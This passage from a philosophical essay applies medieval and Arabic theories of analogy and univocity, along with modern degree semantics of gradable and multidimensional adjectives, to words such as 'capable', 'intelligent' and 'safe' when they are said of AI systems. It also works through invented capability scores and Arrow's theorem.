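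| Proportionality: metaphor | "Smiling", of a person and a meadow | Only the person |
| Proportionality: proper | "Being", of God and a creature | Both |

Analogy of inequality covers general words such as "animal". Humans and donkeys are equally animals, although Cajetan's contemporaries thought humans were the more perfect kind. Cajetan did not regard this as real analogy.

Cajetan's division of analogy depends on two ways of applying a term. *Intrinsic denomination* applies it to a thing for a property the thing itself has, as when we call a dog healthy. *Extrinsic denomination* applies it to a thing for its relation to something else that has the property, as when we call food healthy. Healthy food has properties of its own, such as its vitamins, but health is not one of them. Cajetan claimed that attribution is always extrinsic. He therefore considered proper proportionality the only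 true analogy, because in it both things have the property.

Francisco Suárez, a later scholastic philosopher, denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that attribution can be intrinsic as well as extrinsic, and that the main use of proportionality is to explain metaphor.

Some of Aquinas's own texts support Suárez. Later in *De veritate*, Aquinas says that we call a thing good both because of the goodness within it and because of the first goodness, which that goodness resembles. A creature can therefore be called good through its relation to God and still have goodness of its own. Likewise, we call beardedness a being because of its relation to Socrates, but Socrates really does have a beard. Cajetan could answer that these cases are partly proportional. He even allowed that we may call creatures beings by attribution, if all we have in mind is that they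 reflect God's nature. Still, "healthy" is only one example, so it can't show that attribution is always extrinsic.

McInerny argues that Cajetan was wrong to divide analogy by which things have the property a word signifies. For Aquinas, he says, a word is analogical because of how it signifies a property in different things, whether or not they all have it. If he is right, calling a machine's understanding "analogical" doesn't settle whether the machine has any understanding of its own. It might understand only in the sense that food is healthy, perhaps because it produces text that people can understand. Or it might have its own understanding, which we can explain only by comparison with ours. Anyone who denies that machines understand anything therefore needs a further argument.

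### Could we name what the meanings share?

If related meanings share something, it seems we could define what they share and use the word for that alone, which would make the word univocal. John Duns Scotus made this objection to analogy famous.

Aquinas's followers, known as Thomists, reply that a healthy dog, its food and its urine share an order to one thing, the dog's health, and not a common definition. The obvious candidate for a common definition of "healthy" is "related to health", but this is too broad, because poisons, diseases and hospitals are also related to health and we do not call them healthy for that reason. "Having, preserving or showing health" lists three meanings instead of giving one that they share, and it still mentions the animal's health, which is the primary case.

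Their reply is less convincing for other words. Aquinas says that every "principle" is what comes first in a thing's existence, in its coming to be or in our knowledge of it. This definition seems to fit a spring and a point equally well, and it does not mention any primary case.

McInerny collects texts in which Aquinas denies that analogical words have a common notion, and others in which he gives them one. George Klubertanz, another scholar of Aquinas, thought that Aquinas had changed his mind. McInerny thinks instead that an analogical word can have a common notion, provided that the things the word describes share in that notion unequally. His main example is "virtue", which Aquinas defines as what makes a person and the person's work good. Moral virtues such as courage fit this definition fully. Knowledge of grammar fits it only in part, because it makes someone able to speak well but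 not willing to. McInerny insists that we can't weaken the definition to make it fit courage and grammar equally.

"Virtue" also shows that the primary case need not be the most excellent one. Aquinas ranks wisdom above prudence, yet he thinks prudence is more properly a virtue, because it depends on wanting the right things. So the most advanced AI system could be the best example of capability without being the primary case of "capable".

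McInerny's answer makes it harder to distinguish analogy from univocity. If one definition fits several things to different degrees, an opponent can say that the word has one meaning and that the things merely satisfy it unequally. The medieval logician Walter Burley called such words univocal in a broad sense. The nominalists, who denied that things share common natures, held instead that any supposedly analogical word is either a metaphor or an equivocal word that expresses two separate concepts.

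If we can define a word without mentioning a primary case, the definition test fails and the objection from a shared element succeeds. We can't define "healthy" that way, but we can seemingly define "capable" as "able to do its tasks well", unless "well" itself changes meaning.

### "Intelligence" in people and machines

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, applies this tradition to AI. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter of higher authority dated 15 May, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The 2025 note is more relevant here because it contains an argument about the word "intelligence" itself.

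The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* rejects the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and in AI. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and openness to truth and goodness. When people apply the word to AI, they use it "functionally", to mean producing suitable responses, however the system generates them. On this view, AI can perform tasks but can't think. The note concludes that the word can mislead, and that we should regard AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

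This clearly denies that "intelligence" is univocal. But the Vatican document's chapters on intelligence do not classify the machine use as analogical, metaphorical or equivocal, so a reader has to infer the classification from the argument.

Pure equivocation is a poor account of how "intelligent" applies to humans and machines. The note recalls that John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, defined the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent in a human. That definition mentions human intelligence, so it passes Aquinas's test for a secondary use. The warning that the word misleads also suggests that its meanings are related, since hardly anyone confuses a bank that lends money with the bank of a river. A footnote treats "Artificial Intelligence" as a technical term for the technology, but this explains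 the whole phrase and not what "intelligent" means when we say it of a machine.

Metaphor fits better, because the Vatican repeatedly describes AI as imitating or simulating human abilities. A machine would then be called intelligent somewhat as a meadow is said to smile. But the claim that AI is a *product* of human intelligence points to extrinsic attribution. A procedure is medical because of the doctor who performs it, and an AI system would be intelligent because of the people who made it. On this reading the word is analogical, but the system has no intelligence of its own. Extrinsic attribution fits best overall, although the Vatican also says that AI's computational abilities are "only a fraction" of the human mind's capacities, which suggests that the machine has a small share of the same thing.

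The Vatican's argument depends on its definition of human intelligence. People learn through bodies and relationships, while AI systems learn through data. This difference in how they acquire an ability does not show that "intelligent" means something different for each, just as a mantis shrimp's unusual eyes do not show that it "sees" in a special sense. The Vatican must also claim that calling a person intelligent already refers to the whole person. Someone who thinks "intelligent" means "good at solving problems" for both people and machines will not accept that claim.

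The note also draws the line between narrow and general AI in a different place from the EU. It counts answering questions and generating images as functions of "narrow AI", and treats artificial general intelligence as something researchers hope to build. But its main contrast is between people and machines, so a wider range of tasks would not by itself make a system intelligent in the human sense. Some of its evidence could go out of date, such as the statement that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment, though its claims about the body and the soul don't depend on what AI can do.

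## One meaning in different degrees in Avicenna and Scotus

A word can have one meaning and still apply unequally to different things. Near the end of the thirteenth century, an anonymous commentator on Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* put such words in a category of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his three-part division.

| Notions behind the word | Example | How the things share the word |
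|---|---|---|
| One, shared equally | "Animal", of a human and a donkey | Both are fully animals, though humans are more perfect |
| One, shared unequally | "Being", of Socrates and his beardedness | Both exist, but Socrates comes first |
| Two, in order | "Healthy", of a dog and its food | The dog has health, and the food causes it |

The commentator thought only the words in the middle row stand between univocal and equivocal ones. "Being" expresses a single notion, so it is not equivocal, but that notion applies primarily to some things and secondarily to others, so it is not strictly univocal either. He counted "healthy" as equivocal, although speakers gave it its extra meanings on purpose.

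The three rows show three ways a word such as "capable" could work. If it works like "animal", it has one meaning and applies equally to a chess engine and an agent, and the agent's advantage lies in something else, such as its range. If it works like "being", it still has one meaning, but the two systems have capability unequally. If it works like "healthy", we can explain what makes one of them capable only by mentioning the capability of the other, or of a person.

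John Duns Scotus attacked the whole division in his early works on logic. He argued that only things can stand in an order of before and after, and that two concepts cannot be ordered this way, nor can one concept contain such an order. He therefore treated "being" as equivocal for a logician, like "bank", though he let metaphysicians call it analogical because they study how things depend on one another. He later changed his mind and became the best-known defender of the view that "being" has one meaning.

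### Graded predicates in Avicenna

The idea behind the middle row came from Arabic philosophy. The Greek commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias had called some words between univocal and equivocal "ambiguous". Arabic philosophers from Alfarabi onwards held that the main mark of such words is that they apply to some things before others. Avicenna, who died in 1037, applied the idea to existence. In his *Metaphysics*, available to Latin readers from the twelfth century, he says that being is a notion that things share, but that it belongs to some before others. It is therefore not a genus and does not apply equally to everything under it.

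The Arabic name for this is *tashkīk*, from a word for doubt, since a listener may doubt whether such a word has one meaning or several. Candy (2025) calls it "ambiguous predication", while *Avicenna on Equivocity and Modulation* (2022) uses "modulation". "Ambiguous" can mislead modern readers, because it now describes a word with several meanings, whereas Avicenna thought that existence was one notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Sina's Metaphysics* explains that the notion of being, taken without any condition, applies even to contraries, such as cause and effect or the one and the many.

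In the part of his encyclopaedia, the *Cure*, that deals with Aristotle's categories, Avicenna recognises three ways in which things can share one notion unequally:

- *Before and after.* A substance exists before its accidents, because they exist only in it.
- *More and less deserving.* What exists through itself has a better claim to be called existent than what exists through something else.
- *Stronger and weaker.* Snow has a stronger whiteness than ivory.

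He did not think existence itself could be stronger or weaker. In the *Metaphysics* of the same work he says it varies only by before and after, by whether a thing needs something else to exist, and by whether the thing exists necessarily or only possibly. His example of before and after is a hand turning a key. The hand and the key move at the same moment, and the key's motion need not be weaker, but the key moves because the hand does.

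These orders can run in opposite directions. Suppose a company further trains a general language model until it only sorts legal documents. The narrow model's ability derives from the general model's and so comes after it, yet the narrow model may be stronger at sorting documents. So an argument that general systems come first in one order does not show that they come first in another.

Avicenna's successors argued about what follows when things share one notion unequally. Avicenna had held that in God, the Necessary Existent, existence is not added to an essence. Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī objected that if everything that exists shares the attribute of existence, then existence must be distinct from all existing things, including God, and added to them. As Candy explains, Naṣīr al-Dīn al-Ṭūsī accepted this for contingent things, which might not have existed, but used *tashkīk*, the unequal sharing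 of a notion, to resist it for God. He argued that when things share a notion unequally, what is true of it in one of them need not be true of it in all.

Ṭūsī's point also applies outside theology. A person who is good at designing molecules can nearly always talk about chemistry, whereas a molecule generator may be unable to talk at all. This difference alone doesn't show that "good at designing molecules" has changed its meaning, because the same ability may be accompanied by different abilities in different things.

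Mullā Ṣadrā, a seventeenth-century Persian philosopher, treated intensity as the central case of one meaning applying in different degrees. He held, against Avicenna, that existence itself, and not only our notion of it, is stronger in some things and weaker in others. A bright light and a dim one differ in the same thing they share, which is light, and he thought the same was true of existence. According to *An Avicennian Engagement with Mullā Ṣadrā Šīrāzī* (2020), study of his works displaced Avicenna from the core of the curriculum under the Qajars, who ruled Iran from the late eighteenth century.

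### Scotus's two criteria

Scotus wanted to avoid a quarrel about the word "univocal", so he said what he meant by it. A concept is univocal, Duns Scotus, in *Philosophical Writings*, explains, if it has enough unity to meet two conditions:

1. Affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction.
2. It can serve as the middle term of a syllogism, the term that links the two premises, without a fallacy of equivocation.

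"Bank" fails both conditions. A lender's office far from any river can be a bank and not a bank without contradiction. And "Banks lend money" and "The edge of the Thames is a bank" do not imply that the edge of the Thames lends money. "Animal" meets both conditions, even when we apply it to creatures as different as an ox and a human.

These conditions are less strict than those of the older view. Many of Scotus's contemporaries thought that a univocal word had to pick out a natural kind or some other class within Aristotle's categories. Scotus requires only that the concept function as a single concept in reasoning.

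Cajetan thought this was not enough. In *Cajetan on Scotus on Univocity*, Hochschild (2007) reports his complaint that Scotus had either explained univocal concepts badly or contradicted himself. Cajetan held that two concepts that are only proportionally alike can still produce contradictions and valid inferences. For example, "every principle comes first in something" is true of a spring and of a point, and we can reason from it about both, even though a spring comes first in a river and a point in a line.

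If Cajetan is right, "capable" need not be univocal just because "The agent is capable, but it isn't capable" sounds contradictory. The engine might be related to chess as the agent is to office work, and that likeness might be enough to produce the contradiction. But a follower of Scotus can ask what the likeness is. If the likeness is that both are "doing one's tasks well", and this means the same in both cases, then it is a univocal concept. Cajetan needs the two cases to be alike without any single account of how they are alike.

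Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio I/D8/Q3*, is equally impatient with people who admit that "being" expresses one concept but refuse to call it univocal. He says that a concept with the same account in both cases is univocal, whatever order there is among the things it applies to. That moves "being" out of the middle row of the anonymous commentator's table, but only the label changes. Someone who prefers to say "one notion, shared unequally" can accept Scotus's arguments without calling the result univocity.

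### Certain of one concept, doubtful of others

Scotus's main argument starts from the fact that people can be sure a thing exists while being unsure what kind of existence it has.

1. If someone is certain of one concept and doubtful about others, the concept they are certain of is different from the others.
2. People can be certain that God is a being while doubting whether God is a finite being or an infinite one.
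3. So the concept of being is different from the concept of finite being and from the concept of infinite being.
4. Both of those concepts include the concept of being.
5. So the concept of being is univocal.

He defends the first premise by pointing out that the same concept can't be both certain and doubtful. For the second, he gives the example of the early Greek philosophers, some of whom thought that the first principle of everything was fire, and others water. Each was certain that his principle was a being, but not whether it was created or uncreated. For the fourth, he argues that if we proved to someone that fire is not the first being, that person would give up that belief but still think of fire as a being.

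Scotus's main target was Henry of Ghent, a theologian who died in 1293. Henry thought that we have two concepts of being, one for God and one for creatures, and at first mistake them for one because in both we think of being as undetermined. We think of a creature's being this way when we ignore the limits it actually has, and of God's being this way because nothing could limit it.

Scotus makes several replies:

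- Henry's move would make it impossible to prove that any concept is univocal. Somebody could say that "man" expresses one concept for Socrates and another for Plato, and that they only seem to be one because they are so alike.
- The two supposed concepts have no parts, so we grasp each of them completely or not at all. If we don't notice now that there are two, we never will.
- To see that two concepts are related by analogy, we have to compare them, and to compare them we must already think of them as two.
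- If we had separate concepts of two individuals of the same species, we could easily tell them apart, though these would be even more alike than the concepts of God's being and a creature's.

The first reply is the most useful, because anyone who claims that one apparent concept is really two should have evidence for it and be able to say where the two differ. It doesn't refute Henry, though, since some apparently single concepts really are two, and Aristotle had warned that the meanings of an equivocal word can be so close that the difference goes unnoticed. The second reply works only for concepts without parts.

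Another opponent might say that we are certain only of a disjunction, namely that a thing is either a substance or an accident. Scotus answers that we grasp that a thing is something before we think about any such division. A child who sees a shape in the fog knows that something is there without having heard of substances or accidents.

### The same argument about a capable system

Suppose a tester has access to an unnamed AI system through a plain text box. She sends it a hundred questions about chemistry, and it answers 95 correctly. She is sure that it is capable, but she can't tell whether it is a general-purpose system or one that handles only chemistry. Scotus's argument now runs as follows:

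1. If someone is sure of one concept and unsure about others, the concept they are sure of is different from the others.
2. The tester is sure that the system is capable, but unsure whether it is a capable narrow system or a capable general one.
3. So her concept of being capable is different from both of those concepts.
4. Whichever kind of system it turns out to be, she can go on calling it capable in the same sense.
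5. So "capable" has one meaning for narrow and general systems.

The first premise needs a restriction, because people can be sure that a word applies without knowing what it means in that case. If a friend texts "I'm at the bank", I can be sure that she is at a bank but unsure whether she is beside a river. That doesn't show that "bank" has one meaning. The same goes for "The salmon is healthy" if the friend both keeps fish and cooks them. In both cases I am certain only because my friend used the word, and I know only that one of its meanings fits. The tester's certainty rests instead on 95 correct answers.

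But those answers show only that the system is capable *at chemistry questions*. If "capable" is short for that, the second premise is true, and the argument proves that "capable at chemistry questions" means the same for a narrow system as for a general one. Anyone who thinks generality by itself changes the meaning of "capable" has to explain why the tester can judge the system capable before she knows whether it is narrow or general.

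The argument does not extend to comparing a chess engine with an agent that does office work, since their tasks differ. To extend it, we would need someone who is sure that a system is capable without knowing what it is capable of. Someone would most likely get into that position by hearing a trusted colleague say only "The new system is capable". We can't say whether the listener has learned one definite thing about the system or is in the same position as the friend of the person at the bank unless we already know whether "well" is ambiguous in "able to do its tasks well".

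The fourth premise holds up better. If the tester learned that the system handles only chemistry, she would probably say "It's capable, but only at chemistry". The word "only" corrects an expectation that she or someone else might have had, and she can still call the system capable at chemistry. A colleague who uses "capable" to mean "able to do many kinds of task" would have to take the word back, but he should never have been certain that it applied after seeing only chemistry questions.

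A modern follower of Henry could say that the tester has two concepts that she hasn't told apart, such as success at a fixed set of questions and success at whatever questions come up. Scotus's reply about concepts without parts doesn't answer this, since "capable" plainly has parts, including an idea of a task and an idea of success, but his demand for evidence does help. Evidence for two concepts would be a system that passed the original questions but failed as soon as she reworded them. That difference is real, and a tester should look for it. But a general system can fail on reworded questions too, and a narrow one can pass, so the difference is no reason to think "capable" means one thing for narrow systems and another for general ones.

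### Intense white

If God and creatures are beings in the same sense, something must still distinguish them. We distinguish humans from other animals by adding a feature, rationality. Scotus can't distinguish God from creatures this way, because God would then have parts, one shared with creatures and one not. So he says that God's being is infinite, and that infinity is an *intrinsic mode* of being, which means it is a degree of a quality and not an additional quality.

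Scotus's example is "intense white", which he contrasts with "visible white". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus*, he thinks "visible" expresses a property the white thing has besides its whiteness, while "intense" expresses only how white it is. We can leave out the visibility in thought without changing our idea of the whiteness. But if we leave out the intensity, our idea of the whiteness is incomplete, since every actual white has some degree of intensity.

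Adding a degree doesn't change the concept, because the concept never included one. "White" names a quality, and "intense" specifies how much of it a thing has. "Intense white" is a new composite concept, but "white" means the same in it as in "pale white". In the same way, "being" means the same in "finite being" and "infinite being". Medieval philosophers disagreed about the separate question of how a quality grows more intense.

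Some modifiers change the meaning of the word they are added to. A painted ox is a picture and not an ox, while an intensely white wall is still white. A narrowly capable system seems to be capable, as long as we have its own task in mind, which suggests that "narrowly" works more like "intensely" than like "painted".

But generality is not obviously an intrinsic mode of capability. A large white wall is no whiter than a small one, since its whiteness only covers a larger area. Similarly, an agent that does a thousand tasks as well as a narrow system does one covers more tasks but is no better at any of them. Getting better at chess is more like becoming whiter. People use "more capable" for both kinds of increase, so two people can disagree about which system is more capable even when they mean the same thing by "capable".

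Scotus also thought that every comparison needs something shared that is in some way univocal. This is a stronger claim than that equivocal words don't allow ranking. In the *Ordinatio*, he writes that if someone calls one thing more perfect than another, we can ask "a more perfect what?" A human is a more perfect animal than a donkey, not a more perfect human. Hochschild reports that Cajetan accepted a shared standard but thought that proportional likeness could provide it.

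Scotus's question is easy to answer for AI systems. If an agent is more capable than a chess engine, it is a more capable *computer system*. But the comparison also needs a task, and this answer doesn't specify one.

### Order without a second meaning

Henry's supporters also argued that a creature's being depends on God's, so the two share the word "being" only by attribution, as food and a dog share "healthy". Scotus accepts the dependence but denies that it rules out a common meaning. He says that the species of a genus are ordered to the first of them and still belong to the genus in the same sense. A more familiar case is the metal bar that once defined the metre. Every length in metres depended on the bar's length, yet a table and the bar were long in the same sense.

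So someone can hold that people set the standard for capability, and even that machines get all their abilities from people, without giving "capable" a second meaning for machines. An analogist who claims a second meaning still needs Aquinas's definition test.

Scotus adds that attribution alone would justify too many descriptions. If we called God wise only because God has the idea of wisdom, we could also call God a stone, since God has the idea of a stone. The same objection applies to the view that machines understand only in the sense that people with understanding made them. Hungry people also make machines, but we don't call those machines hungry. There must be some further reason to apply "understands" to machines but not "hungry", and the obvious reason is that the machines do something that resembles understanding.

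According to Scotus, theologians who call God wise start with the wisdom they know in creatures, remove whatever is imperfect in it, and ascribe the rest to God in the highest degree. He thinks this works only if they keep the same concept throughout. Cajetan replied that removing the imperfections produces a new concept, which is only proportionally like the old one. People who call machines capable do something similar when they start from human ability and leave out tiredness, practice and a body. The concept stays the same only if those things were never part of it. "Can add two numbers" clearly keeps its meaning, but "understands" is a harder case because people disagree about whether experience is part of it.

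### One concept without one property

Scotus held that one concept of being applies to both God and creatures, but he agreed with his opponents that the two have no reality in common. The concept therefore can't stand for a feature that both of them have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the historian Richard Cross, who calls such concepts "vicious abstractions". We form them by leaving out whether a thing is finite or infinite, though everything that exists is one or the other. Scotus wrote that a concept can apply to two things even though "nothing of a single nature corresponds in reality" to it.

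His early followers disagreed about how to take this. Antonius Andreas looked for some reality common to God and creatures that would support the concept. Peter of Navarre thought the concept was common only because it was too indefinite to fit either of them properly. Most scholars today, including Cross, read Scotus's thesis as a claim about concepts, not things. William of Ockham, who wrote after Scotus, went further and held that general concepts never need common natures to match them.

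Scotus may not have been fully satisfied with univocity. In a late work he says that it does not matter for his purposes there whether the concept of being is univocal or analogical, so long as it is somehow common to God and creatures. The historian Steven Marrone suggests that Scotus might have given up univocity if he had found something better.

The example of whiteness makes the view look easier to defend than it is. It shows how we can think of a quality without thinking of its degree. But it doesn't support the claim that two things can fall under one concept and share nothing, because pale and intense white share a property, which is why we can put them on one scale. Mullā Ṣadrā's light fits the example better, since on his view the strong and the weak have the same thing in different amounts.

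Jade is closer to what Scotus needs. For centuries, people used the word for a tough, often green stone that they carved. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two minerals of different chemical composition, jadeite and nephrite. A buyer can be sure that a bracelet is jade but unsure which mineral it is, and "jade" need not change its meaning when she finds out. The example is still imperfect, because the two minerals share their toughness and often their colour, whereas Scotus says that God and creatures share no reality.

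"Capable" could be like whiteness for some comparisons and like jade for others. Two systems that answer the same chemistry questions can share a measurable property, the proportion they get right, even if they work in different ways. A chess engine and an office agent may both be "able to do their tasks well" in the same sense, but because of quite different properties, such as accurate evaluation of positions in the engine and reliable handling of instructions in the agent. Predicting how either system would cope with a new task would then require studying those properties separately, just as a jeweller has to find out which mineral a piece of jade is to know how hard it is.

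## How graded adjectives work in modern semantics

Scotus analysed "intense white" as a quality plus a degree of that quality. Linguists now treat adjectives such as "tall" in much the same way. Their account lets us distinguish a change in a word's standard from a change in its meaning, and explains why "capable" is harder to handle than "tall".

### Degrees and standards

An adjective is *gradable* if it allows comparisons, as "tall" does in "taller than". On the standard account, a gradable adjective connects each thing with a *degree*, a point on a scale. "Tall" connects a person with a height, and "expensive" connects a purchase with a cost. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) sets out this account in detail.

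"Ann is taller than Bob" is true if Ann's degree is greater than Bob's. "Ann is tall" mentions only one degree, so the context has to supply another:

"x is tall" is true if and only if height(x) ≥ s(C)

- *x* is the thing we are talking about.
- *height* is a measure function, which takes a thing and returns its degree on the scale of height.
- *C* is the comparison class, such as five-year-olds or adults.
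- *s(C)* is the standard, the degree that something has to reach to count as tall in that class.
- *≥* means "is at least as great as".

This is a simplified version. Kennedy and McNally require the height to exceed a norm or average for the class, and they assume that a silent part of the sentence, which they call *pos*, supplies the standard. In some languages, including Mandarin, *pos* is pronounced.

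Their example is "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive". The sentence is false in a conversation about missions to outer space, because NASA ran the mission cheaply compared with similar projects. But in a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles, the standard is much lower and the sentence is true.

### A new standard is not a new meaning

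"Expensive" measures cost in both conversations, and only the comparison class changes, as with the tall child and the short adult. Liu distinguishes words like "today", which have a rule for finding what they stand for, from polysemous words, which have a conventional set of things they can stand for. "Tall" has a rule, so someone who had never thought about sunflowers' height could start calling some of them tall after seeing one field, without learning a new sense of the word.

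A change of comparison class also never reverses a comparison, because it moves the standard and leaves the degrees where they were.

A change of *scale* is more serious. Kennedy and McNally quote a radio report about an American football player who was "as wide as he is tall". This makes sense because width and height are both lengths. "As wide as he is punctual" is odd because no scale measures both. So if a comparison between two uses of a word fails, the scale may have changed as well as the standard. A successful comparison is weaker evidence that the scale is the same. Comay del Junco points out that being gradable is a feature of a word and doesn't show that the word corresponds to a single graded property.

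### Scales with and without ends

Kennedy and McNally sort scales by whether they have a lowest point, a highest point, both or neither. "Completely" means "to the highest degree", so it can modify an adjective only if the adjective's scale has a highest point. Opposites share a scale but run in opposite directions along it, so the lowest point for "full" is the highest point for "empty".

| Ends of the scale | Example | Where "completely" fits |
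|---|---|---|
| None | "Tall" and "short" | Neither word |
| Bottom only | "Bent" and "straight" | "Straight" |
| Top only | "Safe" and "dangerous" | "Safe" |
| Both | "Full" and "empty" | Both words |

People do say "completely dangerous", but they mean "very dangerous". Kennedy and McNally distinguish this use from the literal one by asking whether anything could have more of the property. It is a contradiction to say that a line is totally straight but could be straighter, whereas I can be totally intrigued by bowling while a friend is even more intrigued.

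The end of a scale can also serve as the standard. A rod is straight only if it has no bend at all, and hands are wet if they have any water on them. Kennedy and McNally call such adjectives *absolute* and adjectives like "tall" *relative*. Adding "half" shows which end is the standard, because a half-open door is open but a half-dead plant is not dead. This account doesn't use a comparison class for absolute adjectives. Sassoon and Toledo contrast "John is tall for a ten-year-old", which is normal, with "This shirt is dirty for a T-shirt", which is odd.

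Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, study pairs such as "clean" and "dirty", "healthy" and "sick", and "safe" and "dangerous". A knife is dirty if it has some dirt on it, and clean only if it has none. They therefore call "dirty" a *partial* adjective and "clean" a *total* one. "Slightly" goes best with partial adjectives and "almost" with total ones, so "slightly dangerous" and "almost safe" sound natural, while "slightly safe" and "almost dangerous" usually don't.

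Rotstein and Winter explain this by placing the standard for "safe" at the point where danger begins. Something with a little danger falls just short of that standard, so it can always be called "almost safe". Something "almost dangerous" would have to be past that point without being dangerous, and we normally call anything past it dangerous. But context can raise the standard for "dangerous". Rotstein and Winter describe a bumpy road that is certainly not safe but is only almost dangerous, because a careful driver could cope with it. They therefore let the standard for "dangerous" fall anywhere on the scale of danger, whereas Kennedy and McNally expect a word like "wet" to apply to anything with even the smallest amount of the property.

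### Calling a system safe

On both accounts, a slightly dangerous thing is dangerous to a small degree, so it isn't safe. A company that admits its agent is slightly dangerous can't also call it safe in the same conversation. But showing that an agent isn't safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, since it may be neither, like the bumpy road.

"Safe" is also harder to establish than "dangerous". A tester can show that an agent is dangerous by finding one way it is likely to cause serious harm, but to show that it is safe, she has to rule out every relevant kind of harm.

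Hardly anything is free of all danger, yet people often call things safe. Kennedy and McNally could treat this as loose talk, as when we call a large theatre empty though a few people are in it, which is strictly false but close enough to be useful. Rotstein and Winter suggest instead that the zero point depends on the context. A cloth with no visible spots is clean if we mean to wear it, but a nurse who needs a bandage will call it clean only if it is sterile.

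If "This agent is safe" is loose talk, it is nearly always false, and people who argue about it are arguing about how much inaccuracy to allow. If the zero moves with context, the sentence can be literally true in one setting and false in another. One mistake in ten thousand messages might count as zero danger for an agent that answers a shop's emails, but not for one that calculates doses for a hospital.

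"Both cars are safe, but this one is safer" favours the moving zero, because if "safe" always meant the very top of the scale, no safe car could be safer than another. Rotstein and Winter discuss the same pattern with two clean towels. "Safe for a motorbike" also sounds better than "dirty for a T-shirt", so "safe" may sometimes work like "tall". But Rotstein and Winter also find that "slightly" fits a total adjective only when the plain word is weaker than the word with "completely", as with "closed". "Slightly safe" sounds odd, which would suggest that "safe" already means "completely safe". The evidence is mixed, but on either explanation a company that calls its system safe tells us little until it says which harms it means and how much risk it treats as zero.

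### Adjectives with several scales

Some adjectives are multidimensional, meaning that whether they apply depends on several underlying dimensions (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, *Multidimensional Adjectives*, 2023). "Healthy", for example, depends on the heart, the joints, freedom from disease and more. One sign that an adjective is multidimensional is that we can specify the respects in which it applies. The linguist Galit Sassoon, in *Multidimensional adjectives*, gives the examples "healthy with respect to blood pressure" and "healthy in most respects", and notes that we can't call something "a bird with respect to size". "Capable" passes this test, because we can say "capable with respect to chess" and "capable in most respects".

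An adjective can have several possible scales without being truly multidimensional. "Long" can measure space, as in "a long rope", or time, as in "a long meeting", but *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives* (Sassoon, 2013) does not count it as multidimensional because we never interpret it by both scales at once.

The dimensions can also combine in different ways. Roughly, a person is healthy if they are healthy in every respect that matters, and sick if they are unhealthy in even one. Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistics, summarises Sassoon's typology, in which words like "healthy" are *conjunctive*, words like "sick" are *disjunctive*, and others are mixed. Her test is whether the word can be followed by an exception. "He is healthy except for an occasional flu" is normal, but "He is sick except for his healthy leg" is not. Both "The agent is capable except at arithmetic"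 and "The chess engine is incapable except at chess" sound acceptable, which suggests that "capable" is mixed. If so, being capable means neither succeeding at everything nor succeeding at just one thing, and we need some other way to combine the dimensions.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden add an *aggregation function* to the theory, which takes the positions of things on each dimension and returns an overall ranking. If A is such a function and only three tasks matter, we can write:

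capability(x) = A(chess(x), writing(x), coding(x))

"Capable" then works like "tall", with capability(x) in place of height(x). The difficult part is choosing A.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented, and each is out of 100.

| System | Chess | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| General model | 40 | 80 | 85 |

One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, in which case we can rank them without weighing one task against another. Neither system dominates here, because the engine is better at chess and the model is better at the other two tasks.

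One simple choice of A is a weighted average. Let w be the weight of chess, and split the rest equally between writing and coding. The engine's overall score is 100w. The model averages 82.5 for writing and coding, so its overall score is 40w + 82.5(1 − w). The engine ranks first when:

100w > 40w + 82.5(1 − w)

142.5w > 82.5

w > 0.58 (approximately)

With equal weights for all three tasks, the model beats the engine by about 68 points to 33. If chess gets 0.7 of the weight, the engine wins by 70 to about 53. The scores on each task are the same in both cases, so testing the systems more carefully would not settle which ranking to use.

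Other choices of A don't average the scores. If we count the tasks each system wins, the model is ahead by two to one. If we multiply the scores, the engine gets zero, however good its chess is. If we compare chess scores first and use the other tasks only to break ties, the engine wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Choosing a way to combine dimensions is like choosing a voting system. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, explain that we can treat each dimension as a voter who ranks the options. The engine ranks higher on chess, while the model ranks higher on writing and coding. We can then combine these rankings using results about elections, including the best-known one, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

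Suppose we know only how the systems rank on each task, and not by how much they differ. We might want a method that meets these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It ranks every pair of systems, and if it puts P above Q and Q above R, it puts P above R.
- If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on how those two rank on each task.
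- No single task always decides the overall order.

Arrow proved that no method meets all of these conditions when there are at least two voters and three options. We could compare two systems without this problem by counting the tasks each one wins, but it arises once we add a third, as another set of invented scores shows.

| System | Chess | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 30 |
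| Q | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| R | 60 | 30 | 90 |

P beats R at chess and writing, R beats Q at chess and coding, and Q beats P at writing and coding. If we rank each pair by number of wins, P is above R, R is above Q, and Q is above P, so no system comes first.

There are several ways out, each with a cost:

- *Accept circles.* We can go on counting wins, but "more capable" then sometimes fails to pick out a best system.
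- *Leave some pairs unranked.* We can rank one system above another only if it dominates. This is safe but says nothing about the engine and the model.
- *Let one task dominate.* *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* proposes hierarchies of dimensions for some cases, in which lower dimensions matter only when higher ones tie. A tiny advantage at chess could then outweigh any difference in coding.
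- *Use more than rankings.* If we can say how large the differences are, and compare differences between tasks, we can use weighted averages. If each scale has a true zero but we can't compare units between scales, we can multiply scores.

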